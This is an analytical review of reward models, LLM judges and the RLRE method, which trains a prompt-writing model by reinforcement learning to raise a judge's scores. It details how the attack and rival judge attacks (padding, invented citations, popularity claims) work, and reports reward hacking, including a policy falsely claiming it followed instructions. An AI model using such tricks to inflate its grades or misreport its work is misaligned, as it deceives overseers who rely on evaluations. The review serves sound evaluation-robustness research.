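# Reverse-Engineering Human and Model Preferences with Reinforcement Learning: Attacks, Audits, and Uses Against Toxicity and Bias

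## Preference functions, reward models and judges

A large language model can answer a question in many ways, and its developers need to rank the answers. People do some of the ranking, but other models now do most of it at scale because people are slow and expensive. The rule a person or model uses to rank or score responses is called a *preference function*. Usually nobody has written this rule down. It is implicit in the raters' habits, or in the weights of a network trained on their choices.

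Reverse-engineering a preference function means working out from the outside what it rewards. Reinforcement learning suits this task because it trains a model by reinforcing whichever of its attempts score well, and a model that learns to score well has learned something about the scorer. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write instructions that raise another model's grades, a technique they called Reinforcement Learning for Reverse Engineering (RLRE). They used it to attack automatic grading. They also suggested, without testing it, that the same technique could reduce toxicity or mitigate bias. How well that would work depends on what this kind of training extracts from a grader and on what the grader rewards in the first place.

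### From comparisons to a reward model

Human raters usually compare. They see one prompt with two responses and pick the better one. A reward model turns a large pile of such choices into a number for any single response. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full, rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. Each response $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the chance that a rater prefers $i$ to $j$ is $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ gives the form that engineers use:

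$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance of winning, a gap of 2 gives it 88%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 100 to every reward leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a reward of 6 has meaning only relative to another reward. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, the added constant could even differ from prompt to prompt without affecting any comparison. The size of a difference is also hard to compare between models. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, ran twenty-seven reward models and preference-trained policies through the same tests. Because each model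 has its own scale, they counted how often each one ranked a pair in a given order rather than comparing score margins across models.

To build a reward model, engineers take a language model and add a small layer that converts its final internal state into one number, the reward. They then adjust the weights to reduce the loss $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the rewards of the responses the rater chose and rejected, and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss is 0.31 when the model scores the chosen response 1 point above the rejected one, but 1.31 when it scores it 1 point below, and the correction to the weights is then stronger. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI did this with comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

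The loss has no term for accuracy, honesty or tone, so the reward model can use any feature of the text that helps predict the raters' choices, including features the raters would be embarrassed to have rewarded.

### How a judge differs

A judge is a language model that grades other models' responses, usually by following a prompt. It reads the question, one or more responses, and a rubric (written grading criteria), then writes a short assessment that ends with a verdict or a score. One widely used prompt, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench, lists criteria including helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also has an instruction to ignore the length and order of the responses and the assistants' names.

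In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the trade-off between reward models and judges as they see it at OpenAI. A reward model learns from up to millions of human judgments, but it also picks up unintended labelling artefacts from them. A judge uses criteria that anyone can read and change, but developers calibrate it against only a small set of human preferences. Lambert notes that prompted judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

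Even when a judge's criteria are readable, its preference function is not, because the rubric is only one input to a large network and the score depends on the whole network. Alazraki and colleagues collect earlier findings that judges favour longer responses, their own generations, attractive formatting and answers that cite an authority, even a made-up one. Some also favour whichever response comes first. No sensible rubric gives points for a fake book citation, so the written criteria describe at best part of what the judge rewards.

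### Reinforcement learning on a score

Once a reward model or judge exists, training on it is a loop. The *policy*, which is the model in training, samples one or more responses to a prompt. The grader scores each response. The algorithm then updates the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the loop starts again with new prompts, often for thousands of rounds. A KL penalty holds the policy near its starting point by charging it for drifting away from a frozen copy of the original model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.)

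In symbols, the policy $\pi$ maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ a response, $r$ the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen starting model, and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. The divergence is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. A response that the policy now gives ten times as often as the starting model did costs it about $2.3\beta$ each time it appears. A small $\beta$ makes drift cheap.

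The objective has an exact best answer, which is useful for seeing what the training pushes towards:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal policy is the starting model with the probability of each response reweighted by its reward, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to 1. In practice, training approximates this policy at best.

Suppose a judge follows a hidden rule that gives every answer 4 points, adds 3 if the answer is correct, and adds 2 if it has headings. A model that is right 45% of the time and never uses headings averages $4 + 0.45 \times 3 = 5.35$. If it adds headings to every answer, its average rises to 7.35, but its accuracy is still 45%. A model that is always right but never uses headings averages 7, so it ranks below the less accurate model with headings.

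How far training shifts the model towards headings depends on $\beta$. Suppose the starting model uses headings in 10% of its answers and gets each question either always right or always wrong, so that training can change only the layout. The formula then multiplies the odds of headings by $e^{2/\beta}$. With $\beta = 2$, the share of answers with headings rises from 10% to 23%. With $\beta = 1$ it reaches 45%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it reaches 86%. The penalty doesn't distinguish cosmetic changes from real improvements, so it would slow a shift towards correct answers by the same rule.

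*Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without achieving what its designers wanted to measure. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) attributes it to limited training data. Because raters have compared only a small range of responses, a policy trained to score well moves outside that range, where the reward model's scores are unreliable. Lambert writes that in such a run the reward typically keeps climbing, while real quality improves for a time and then declines.

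*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) reports a case that closely resembles the toy example. A policy trained on the verdicts of a reward model named Rubric-ARM-8B scored 62.0 on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, 9.1 points above the model it started from. After a correction for style, the gain was only 2.5 points. The policy's average fell from 77.0 to 73.8 on IFEval, which checks whether responses obey instructions such as word limits, and from 51.7 to 39.3 on another instruction-following test. Yet 56 of its 541 IFEval responses explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions, compared with one from the starting model. A judge without tools can check such a claim only by reading the response, whereas a program that counts the words is unaffected by it.

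### Three aims that share a name

People use "reverse engineering" for at least three different jobs here, and the jobs need different access to the grader.

Exploiting a preference function requires only its scores. In RLRE, the trainers send responses to a judge and use only the whole number from 1 to 10 that it returns. The resulting system scores higher, and nobody needs to know why.

To describe a preference function in words, an investigator needs to see which of two responses the grader prefers, and how strongly, over many pairs. Sodhi and colleagues trained a model to write rubrics from such comparisons, rewarding it when a judge that followed the rubric agreed with a reward model's preferences. A person can read, dispute and edit these rubrics.

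The most ambitious of these tasks is to recover the function as a formula or as a network that computes equivalent scores. Researchers often attempt this with the least access, and may have only the behaviour of a model that someone else trained on the hidden reward. Inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) and *IR$^3$* (2026) apply it to language models.

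Success at exploiting does not imply success at the other two. In the toy example, a policy can earn the 2 points for headings by adding them by chance. The rise in its average score shows only that something it changed was worth 2 points.

### What scores cannot identify

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much each kind of evidence can reveal about a reward function, given unlimited data. Their starting point is simple. If two reward functions would produce exactly the same evidence, no quantity of that evidence can tell them apart. Their theorems cover decisions over many steps, but for a single prompt with a single response they reduce to something short:

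- Exact scores fix the reward of every response that can actually occur.
- Noisy comparisons of the Bradley–Terry kind fix the rewards up to an added constant.
- Comparisons without noise fix only the order.
- The behaviour of a policy that always gives a top-scoring response shows which responses are on top, and almost nothing about the rest.

Noise in a rater's choices helps because it shows the size of the reward gap between two responses. A rater who picks one response 88 times in 100 reveals a gap of 2, and a rater who picks it 98 times in 100 reveals a gap of 4. A rater with no noise would pick it 100 times in both cases. A policy trained with a KL penalty also reveals more about its reward than a perfect maximiser does. Anyone who knows $\beta$ and can read the probabilities of both the policy and the reference model can use the formula for $\pi^*$ to compute the reward up to a constant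 for each prompt, provided training reached its optimum.

All of these results assume that the observer has the right model of how the evidence was produced, which Skalse and colleagues think unlikely to hold perfectly in practice. The results also place no constraints on the reward of responses that never occur. This matters a good deal for language models, whose stylistic habits occur together.

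If every answer with headings in the toy judge example is also long, and every answer without headings is short, three different judges fit the same scores: one gives 2 points for headings, one gives 2 points for length, and one gives 1 point for each.

| Answer | Rewards headings | Rewards length | Rewards both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, plain, short | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Correct, plain, short | 7 | 7 | 7 |
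| Wrong, headings, long | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Correct, headings, long | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wrong, headings, short (never occurs) | 6 | 4 | 5 |

One answer from the last row is enough to show which of the three rules the judge follows, while more scores from the first four rows would add nothing. But a policy in training has no particular reason to write that answer, because long answers with headings already earn full marks under all three rules. This ambiguity is harmless to someone who wants only a high score, as Skalse and colleagues' framework makes precise, but anyone who wants to report what the judge rewards has to resolve it first.

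Features are bundled in real preference data too. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence that reward models typically rely on several correlated surface features, each of which carries some information about quality. For example, raters choose longer responses more often, and some of those responses are better. Two methods for removing length from the reward both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favour the longer response.

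*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) intervenes on one feature at a time, using pairs of responses that differ by a controlled edit, and compares reward models' preferences with people's. The models often give the edited feature more weight than people do. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs in which one response is at least 1.3 times as long as the other and has at least as much Markdown formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. This separates length and formatting from quality, but it separates them from each other only in pairs where both responses have the same amount of formatting.

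*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more optimistic result. It proves that the features behind intended preferences can in theory be distinguished from spurious ones, even when the spurious ones are unlabeled. The proof assumes a model of how the text was generated, and this assumption supplies extra information. In the toy case, the information missing from the first four rows of the table would also have to come from outside.

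### Two meanings of "bias"

The headings bonus is an example of *judge bias*, a preference for features unrelated to quality. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) define it formally in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. An ideal judge's verdict depends only on $Q$, how well each response does the task. An actual verdict may also depend on $Z$, features such as length or tone, and on $C$, the context, such as a remark that most people prefer one of the answers. A judge is biased if changes in $Z$ or $C$ systematically shift its verdicts while $Q$ stays fixed. Under this definition, a judge that accepts 7 as the square root of 36 has made an error but isn't showing bias, because it has misjudged $Q$.

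*Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* (2026) defines *social bias* as unwarranted inferences about social groups that produce social harms. For example, a model that assumes a nurse is a woman shows social bias, which is different from a preference for formatting such as headings. Alazraki and colleagues list mitigating bias, alongside reducing toxicity, as a future use of RLRE beyond attacks, and they probably mean social bias. Toxicity is distinct from both social bias and formatting preferences. A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate of how abusive or offensive a text is, and the classifier can be wrong, like any other grader.

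The two kinds of bias overlap in Zhou and colleagues' list of twelve judge biases, which includes gender and race alongside length and attractive formatting. A judge may score a response differently because the text contains a cue to someone's identity. *Evaluating Second-Order Bias of LLMs Through Epistemic Entitlement* examines *second-order bias*, in which a judge assessing a prejudiced text applies stereotypes of its own, for instance about what sort of person would find the text acceptable.

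Training a model against a reward score may not remove social bias, because the reward model that produces the score may be biased too. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes, and that prompting them towards a group's views did not fix this. Ghazaryan and Dönmez gave reward models short contexts, each with a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation. Leading models scored the anti-stereotyped text higher for race and religion but the stereotyped text higher for gender and profession, and these opposite tendencies nearly cancel out when averaged.

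Choosing a reward model with a higher benchmark score only partly helps reduce stereotyping. Across 24 models, Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that those with higher scores on RewardBench, the standard benchmark, tended to avoid stereotypes about race (a rank correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52) more, but stereotypes about gender somewhat less (−0.37). A policy that faithfully learned such a model's preferences would probably drop some stereotypes and keep others, and its average bias score could still look good.

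## How a prompt-writing model is trained on a judge's scores

RLRE chains three language models together. The *preamble generator* writes instructions, the candidate answers a question under those instructions, and the judge grades the answer. Training uses the judge's scores to update the generator's weights, while the candidate and the judge stay frozen.

For each question in the training set, Alazraki and colleagues run four steps:

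1. The generator reads the question together with a fixed instruction and writes two different preambles.
2. The candidate answers the question twice, once under each preamble.
3. The judge reads the question with one answer at a time, writes a short critique, and gives a whole-number score from 1 to 10.
4. The training algorithm compares the two scores and adjusts the generator, so that the preamble behind the better answer becomes more likely and the other one less likely.

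The judge never sees the preamble, so the preamble can raise the score only by changing the candidate model's answer. A request for a high score would not help unless the candidate repeated it in its answer.

In early experiments, the generator tended to answer the question itself. The final version of the fixed instruction therefore tells it to act as an adviser to a student and give general advice that would earn a high mark, without answering the question or hinting at the answer. As a result, even before training, the generator writes something like sensible exam advice.

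Training a separate generator is more complicated than training the candidate directly on the judge's scores, but it has several advantages. The generator can be much smaller than the candidate and can serve several candidates. The candidate keeps its original abilities, and its style is less likely to change noticeably. The method also works on a model that outsiders can use only through a paid interface and can't retrain. A later system, Advisor Models, uses the same arrangement to learn users' unstated preferences.

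Researchers were using reinforcement learning to train prompt-writing models before RLRE. In 2022, Microsoft researchers built Promptist, a language model trained this way to rewrite people's requests to an image generator. Part of its reward came from a model that predicts how attractive a picture looks. RLPrompt, from the same year, used reinforcement learning to write short prompts for frozen language models. Alazraki and colleagues say their purpose is new because, as far as they know, nobody had optimised preambles for a frozen model to deceive a judge. Earlier attacks on judges mostly added text to a finished answer.

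### The objective and the loss

Formally, the generator $\pi$ should maximise the average score

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{p\sim\pi(\cdot\mid i,q)}\;\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C(\cdot\mid p,q)}\big[R(q,c)\big]$$

where $q$ is a question from the training set $D$, $i$ the fixed instruction, $p$ a preamble, $C$ the candidate model, $c$ its answer, and $R$ the judge's score. The preamble $p$ is missing from $R(q,c)$ because it affects the score only through $c$.

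For two preambles $p$ and $p'$, with answers $c$ and $c'$, the training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(p,p')=\Big(R(q,c)-R(q,c')-\beta\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(p\mid i,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p\mid i,q)}-\ln\frac{\pi(p'\mid i,q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(p'\mid i,q)}\Big]\Big)^2$$

Each logarithm measures, in nats, how much more likely the generator is than its untrained copy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to write that preamble. One nat is a factor of $e$, about 2.7. The loss is zero when $\beta$ times the difference between the two log-ratios equals the difference between the two scores. The score difference is therefore a target for how far apart training should move the two preambles' probabilities.

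Suppose the first answer scores 8 and the second 6 at the start of training. The generator and its copy are still identical, so both log-ratios are 0 and the loss is $(8-6)^2 = 4$. With $\beta = 0.03$, the value Alazraki and colleagues use, the slope of the loss with respect to the difference in log-ratios is $-2 \times 0.03 \times 2 = -0.12$. The slope is negative, so a gradient step makes the first preamble more likely relative to the second. Once the difference has grown to 10 nats, the loss is $(2-0.3)^2 = 2.89$, and gradient steps still increase the difference. The loss reaches zero when the difference is $2/0.03$, or about 67 nats. Past that point the loss rises again, and gradient steps reduce the difference.

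If both answers had scored 8, the loss would have started at 0 and the generator would have learned nothing from the pair. Such ties are probably common, since there are only ten possible scores.

A difference of 67 nats means the odds of the first preamble against the second have grown by a factor of about $10^{29}$. With $\beta = 1$, the same two scores would give a difference of only 2 nats, a factor of about 7. Alazraki and colleagues chose $\beta = 0.03$ by tuning. They accept that this value lets the preambles drift from ordinary language, since a preamble has to influence the candidate but doesn't have to read well.

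Although $10^{29}$ is a large number, the drift allowed per token is small. A preamble can run to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 67 nats spread evenly over 512 tokens is 0.13 nats each, or a rise of about 14% in each token's probability.

### Contrastive Policy Gradient

The loss is an adaptation of Contrastive Policy Gradient (CoPG), an algorithm from Cohere, the AI company where most of the RLRE team worked. Flet-Berliac, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Policy Gradient*, wrote it as a quantity to maximise. With $G$ for the gap between the two rewards and $\Delta$ for the difference between the two log-ratios, that quantity is $\Delta\,(G-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta)$. Expanding the RLRE loss gives

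$$(G-\beta\Delta)^2 = G^2-2\beta\,\Delta\big(G-\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Delta\big)$$

The generator can't change $G^2$ once the judge has scored the pair, so lowering the squared loss is equivalent to raising the CoPG quantity. The main difference is that CoPG rewards the policy for the text it wrote, while RLRE rewards it for an answer that a different model wrote after reading that text.

This makes the reward noisier, because the same preamble can lead to a good answer on one try and a poor one on the next. If the candidate's two answers are independent, the noise only adds a constant to the expected loss, and the target becomes the difference between the two preambles' average scores.

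Flet-Berliac and colleagues prove that their objective has a single best policy, the same reweighted starting model $\pi^*$ that solves the ordinary KL-penalised problem. This policy also minimises the squared loss, because under it $R-\beta\ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ has the same value for every preamble, so the gap in average scores and the penalty cancel for every pair. With $\beta = 0.03$, each extra point of average score multiplies a preamble's odds by $e^{33}$.

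Their proof also holds when the training samples come from a distribution other than the current policy, as long as every text the reference model could write has some chance of appearing. RLRE needs this because it takes two gradient steps on each batch, so at the second step the preambles come from a slightly outdated generator. It also samples the training preambles at a temperature of 4, which makes unlikely tokens far more common than they would be under the generator's own probabilities.

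Most methods need a correction for such mismatched samples. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) finds that only two designs keep the right optimum. One weights each sample by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions, which works badly for long texts. The other combines a KL penalty with a particular baseline, a number subtracted from the reward before each update. CoPG fits the second design because, at the optimum, the second sample's reward minus its penalty equals the required baseline.

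Alazraki and colleagues give several reasons for choosing CoPG over better-known alternatives. Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), long the standard algorithm for training on a reward model, needs an additional network, the critic, to estimate how well a response is going. CoPG has no critic and treats a whole preamble as one action, which saves memory and, they say, makes the method less sensitive to its settings. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) also has no critic, but it learns from pairs labelled "better" and "worse", so it would treat scores of 8 and 6 the same as scores of 8 and 7. CoPG can use any numerical reward, and they say it also converges faster than DPO.

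These arguments are mostly about how the algorithms work. Alazraki and colleagues report no generator trained with PPO or DPO, so nobody knows how much the choice of algorithm affected the result. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) also notes that CoPG could be less efficient in practice than simpler policy-gradient methods, because standard training software is heavily optimised for those methods.

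Flet-Berliac and colleagues had tested CoPG only on fixed datasets, with a toy problem and a summarisation task. In May 2025, Alazraki and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, they were the first to make a similar method work online, with fresh samples during training. But Cohere had described online CoPG a month earlier in its technical report *Command A* (2025), as part of the final training of its flagship model. That run also used two samples per prompt. To limit drift, it added a further penalty for moving away from the reference model and some ordinary supervised training on high-quality text, whereas the RLRE loss limits drift only through $\beta$.

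### Models, data and cost

Alazraki and colleagues trained three generators, each with its own candidate. The steps in the table are for the version that did best on validation questions.

| Pipeline | Generator | Candidate | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B+R7B | Command R7B | Command R7B | 600 |
| Command R7B+R | Command R7B | Command R (35 billion parameters) | 1,000 |
| Llama 8B+70B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 600 |

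The judge in all three pipelines was Command R+, a Cohere model with 104 billion parameters, which graded responses using the MT-Bench prompt. In two of the pipelines, every other model also came from Cohere. Alazraki and colleagues lacked the computing power to tune the settings for each pipeline, so they tuned them on the first and reused them on the other two. They think further tuning would have helped most with the Llama models.

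The training questions came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 prompts drawn from several older datasets. It covers writing, coding, mathematics, general knowledge and trick questions with false premises. No person rated anything during training. The only source of the "human preferences" in the paper's title is the judge, which was trained earlier to predict them.

The longest run took 1,000 steps, with 64 questions per step and two answers per question, for a total of 128,000 calls to the judge. These calls cost about $500, or 0.4 cents each. The two shorter runs needed 76,800 calls each. The $500 doesn't include the candidate's answers or the hardware, which was a 64-chip Google machine for the Command generators and a single Nvidia H100 for the Llama one.

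Even so, the attack needs far fewer judge calls than an earlier one by Raina, Liusie and Gales, which searches a vocabulary of 20,000 words for a short phrase that raises the score of any answer it follows. Running that search on the UltraFeedback questions would take about four billion calls, some 30,000 times as many. Alazraki and colleagues also considered training against a panel of several judges, which might have produced preambles that work on a wider range of judges, but they decided against it because of the cost and the delays from overloaded servers.

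### How much the generator needs to read

Two variations of the experiment withhold information from the generator. In one, it gets a generic request for exam advice instead of the question. In the other, it gets only the marker that opens its turn and can write anything. The table gives the judge's average MT-Bench score over five runs.

| Candidate | No preamble | Question and instruction | Instruction only | Neither |
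|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.93 | 7.76 | 7.70 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 8.18 | 8.14 | 8.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.22 | 8.19 | 8.18 |

Withholding the question from the generator reduces Command R7B's gain by about a quarter. The other two candidates lose 0.04 and 0.03 points, less than the scores vary from run to run. Most of what the generators learned therefore seems to apply across questions. One could probably write a single preamble that suits almost any question and reuse it without running a generator.

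Alazraki and colleagues take the results as a sign that the attack is robust, since even the stripped-down versions score above every other attack they tried. For Llama, the margin over the best of those attacks is 0.01 or 0.02 points, so the claim is better supported for the Command models.

Alazraki and colleagues report no control scores for an untrained generator given the same instruction. Exam advice might raise a judge's scores without any reinforcement learning, so part of the gain in the "question and instruction" column might come from the instruction. The last column is better evidence that the training matters, because the generator there has no advice to start from.

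### Whether anyone can read the preambles

Alazraki and colleagues list interpretability among the advantages of RLRE because the preambles are natural-language instructions that people can analyse. If this were generally true, the method would not only exploit a judge but also produce a readable account of what the judge rewards.

When the Command generators have an instruction to follow, they write plans for an answer, with advice to read the question carefully, work in steps, show the reasoning, use the right terms and check the result. Someone reading a few of these plans might guess that the judge gives higher scores to orderly, well-signposted answers, and the change in the answers' layout fits that guess.

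But the preambles also contain much else. For a request to draft a short email asking a supervisor for feedback on a report, one generator added advice about studying the supervisor's publications and watching for conflicts of interest. This advice probably didn't earn any points. The reward applies to the whole preamble, so training makes useless lines more likely along with useful ones. Deleting one sentence at a time and grading the new answers would show which ones help, but Alazraki and colleagues don't report doing this.

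A preamble is also an instruction to one particular candidate. If it asks for clear structure, the candidate may also write longer answers, and then we can't tell from the preamble's text whether structure or length raised the score. The same problem arose with headings and length in the toy judge example.

Without any instruction, the Command generators still write fluent English, but it no longer relates to the task. The published examples are a note on how software versions are numbered and a list of commonly confused verbs. Text like this raised Command R7B's average score from 7.29 to 7.70, but we can't learn anything about the judge from reading it.

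The Llama preambles make even less sense. When given the question, the generator repeats one vague phrase over and over. With only the generic instruction, it produces long strings of letters, and with no instruction, it produces a jumble of word fragments and capitals. Alazraki and colleagues also tried random strings of the same length, which did not raise the scores. Something in the trained strings therefore changes how the candidate answers, but a person can't tell what it is by reading them.

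Alazraki and colleagues attribute the difference to the low $\beta$, which they had tuned for Command, and to differences in how the two families of models were originally trained. The low $\beta$ is probably only part of the explanation. If the tokens of a 512-token string are, on average, 1 nat less likely under the starting model than those of ordinary prose, then at $\beta = 0.03$ the ideal policy would prefer the string only if it earned $512 \times 0.03$, or about 15 points more, but the judge's scale spans only 9. Repeated phrases incur a smaller penalty than one might expect, since a language model easily predicts a phrase it has just written five times. Strings of unrelated letters probably don't get this reduction, at least until they start to repeat.

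Two other features of the training may have contributed. At a temperature of 4, a token that is 10,000 times less likely than the most likely one becomes only 10 times less likely. A large vocabulary contains many such tokens, so much of the text that the Llama generator learned from could have been close to noise. The loss also compares only the difference between two log-ratios, so if both preambles in a pair have drifted equally far from ordinary language, that pair does not push the generator back towards it. The extra safeguards in the Command A run don't have this weakness.

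Alazraki and colleagues suggest that forcing preambles (or a model's written reasoning) to stay within natural language may limit performance. The evidence for this is weak. The largest gain, 0.64 points, came from readable preambles, while the Llama preambles gained 0.16. The candidates differ, so this doesn't prove that readable preambles work better either. A fair test would train the same generator and candidate at several values of $\beta$ and compare the scores.

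Unreadable prompts were already familiar before RLRE. The best prompts from RLPrompt in 2022 were often ungrammatical, and many of them still worked when its developers tried them on other language models. Training that rewards a prompt writer only for results does not push it to write clearly. The candidate's answers, which people can compare with and without the preamble, will probably reveal more about what the judge rewarded in RLRE than the preambles themselves.

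## What the trained prompts did to scores, and what they did not improve

Alazraki and colleagues tested their preamble generators on MT-Bench, which has 160 open-ended questions in eight subjects. The questions come in pairs, and the second asks the model to adapt its first answer to a new constraint. Command R+, which was also the judge during training, graded every answer from 1 to 10. The scores below are averages over five runs.

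| Candidate | No attack | Refinement | Fixed phrase | Trained preambles | Gain over no attack | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 7.29 | 7.61 | 7.41 | 7.93 | 0.64 | 0.22 to 1.00 |
| Command R | 7.83 | 7.95 | 7.92 | 8.18 | 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8.06 | 8.13 | 8.17 | 8.22 | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.59 |

"Refinement" and "fixed phrase" are the strongest of the five earlier attacks in the comparison. The refinement attack shows the judge an answer followed by a polished version of it. The fixed phrase comes from the vocabulary search by Raina, Liusie and Gales. The other three attacks are padding the answer, adding an invented book citation and claiming that most people liked the answer. Padding lowered Llama's score to 7.89.

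The trained preambles scored highest for all three candidates, but the comparison favours them somewhat. The generators had trained against the same judge that graded the test. The fixed phrase had been learned on a different dataset, because repeating the search on the new training questions would have required too many resources.

For the Command models, the trained preambles beat the best earlier attack by at least 0.23 points, well above the variation between runs. For Llama, they beat the fixed phrase by only 0.05 points, which could easily be chance, since the standard deviations between runs are 0.08 for the preambles and 0.06 for the phrase.

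The intervals in the last column come from a paired bootstrap, which resamples the pairs of answers many times, recomputes the gain each time and keeps the middle 95% of the results. All three exclude zero, though Llama's only just does. Oddly, their midpoints are about 0.61, 0.59 and 0.31, while the gains are 0.64, 0.35 and 0.16. Command R's interval reaches 0.10 below the gain and 0.58 above it, which looks too lopsided for an average over 160 questions, even though a few answers with very large gains can stretch the upper end of a bootstrap interval. Perhaps the intervals come from a single run or from a different set of answers, but Alazraki and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. The size of the gain is therefore less certain for Command R and Llama than the averages suggest.

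They also write that first answers benefited most, but this is true only when the preambles are compared with the other attacks. Compared with no attack, second answers gained 0.67, 0.35 and 0.24 points for the three candidates, and first answers gained 0.61, 0.36 and 0.09. The training data had no second turns, so the preambles' effect carried over to a kind of question the generators had not been trained on.

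### Where the points came from

The gains are very uneven across subjects:

| Subject | Command R7B | Command R | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +3.08 | +1.17 | −0.25 |
| Coding | +1.16 | +0.41 | −0.21 |
| Reasoning | +0.64 | +0.71 | +1.45 |
| Roleplay | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.10 |
| STEM | +0.12 | +0.04 | +0.11 |
| Humanities | +0.04 | −0.02 | +0.02 |
| Writing | −0.02 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
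| Extraction | −0.06 | +0.19 | +0.05 |

Command R7B's maths score rose from 3.43 to 6.51. This accounts for 60% of the model's overall gain, although each subject has only 20 questions. Maths, coding and reasoning together account for 95%. For Llama, the reasoning questions account for more than the whole gain, because its maths score fell from 7.48 to 7.23 and its coding score also fell. In coding, the refinement attack scored higher than the preambles for all three candidates.

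One likely reason for this pattern is that scores in the other subjects had little room to rise. Without an attack, the candidates already averaged between 8.8 and 8.9 in STEM and the humanities, and the judge seems to rarely give scores above 9. With preambles, Command R7B's STEM answers averaged exactly 9.00, with no variation between runs. Scores could rise a lot only where the candidate often did badly, which in maths and reasoning usually means getting the answer wrong.

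### Accuracy and human ratings

On maths and reasoning questions, the MT-Bench judge gets a reference solution to compare with each answer, so a jump in score from 3.43 to 6.51 would normally mean the model had solved many more problems. Alazraki and colleagues checked this by comparing final answers with the correct ones. Across all three candidates, accuracy in the two subjects was 45.9% without preambles and 44.2% with them.

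Three candidates each answered 40 questions, making 120 answers per run, so the drop amounts to about two answers. That is too small to show that the preambles did harm. The figure also combines the candidates, so Command R7B could have improved while the others got worse. But if it had solved six more maths problems, the other 100 answers would have needed about eight more failures, which is possible but unlikely.

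In one published example, Command R7B has to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3. Without a preamble, the model writes down a suitable formula, makes an arithmetic mistake and answers 7. With a preamble, its response looks more like a textbook solution, with four numbered steps under bold headings, the last labelled as the conclusion, but its answer of 10 is further from the correct area.

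Most MT-Bench questions have no single correct answer, so machine learning experts also rated all of Command R7B's answers from 1 to 10. They didn't know which answers came from the attack. The average was 6.22 without preambles and 6.24 with them. The number of answers rated "Good" went from 118 to 113, "Fair" from 50 to 54 and "Poor" from 72 to 73. The raters agreed fairly well with one another (a rank correlation of 0.78).

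The paper gives no interval for the 0.02 difference in human ratings. The mix of labels suggests that individual ratings vary by roughly 3 points around their average. With 240 ratings on each side, the difference would then be uncertain by about half a point in either direction. A human gain as large as the judge's 0.64 is therefore unlikely, but the raters could have missed a gain of 0.2 or 0.3.

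### Did the method recover human preferences?

The humans in the study saw no improvement, although the paper's title refers to reverse-engineering human preferences and its conclusion states that this succeeded. If the judge's average score rises by 0.64 points and the human average by 0.02, the generator has mostly found features that the judge rewards and people don't, which is close to the opposite of what the title claims.

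Alazraki and colleagues suggest that the improved layout may be the only cause of the higher scores, whether or not the answers are correct. If so, the generator learned a preference about presentation. They describe judges as models trained to predict human preferences, so the preference for tidy layout could well have come from people.

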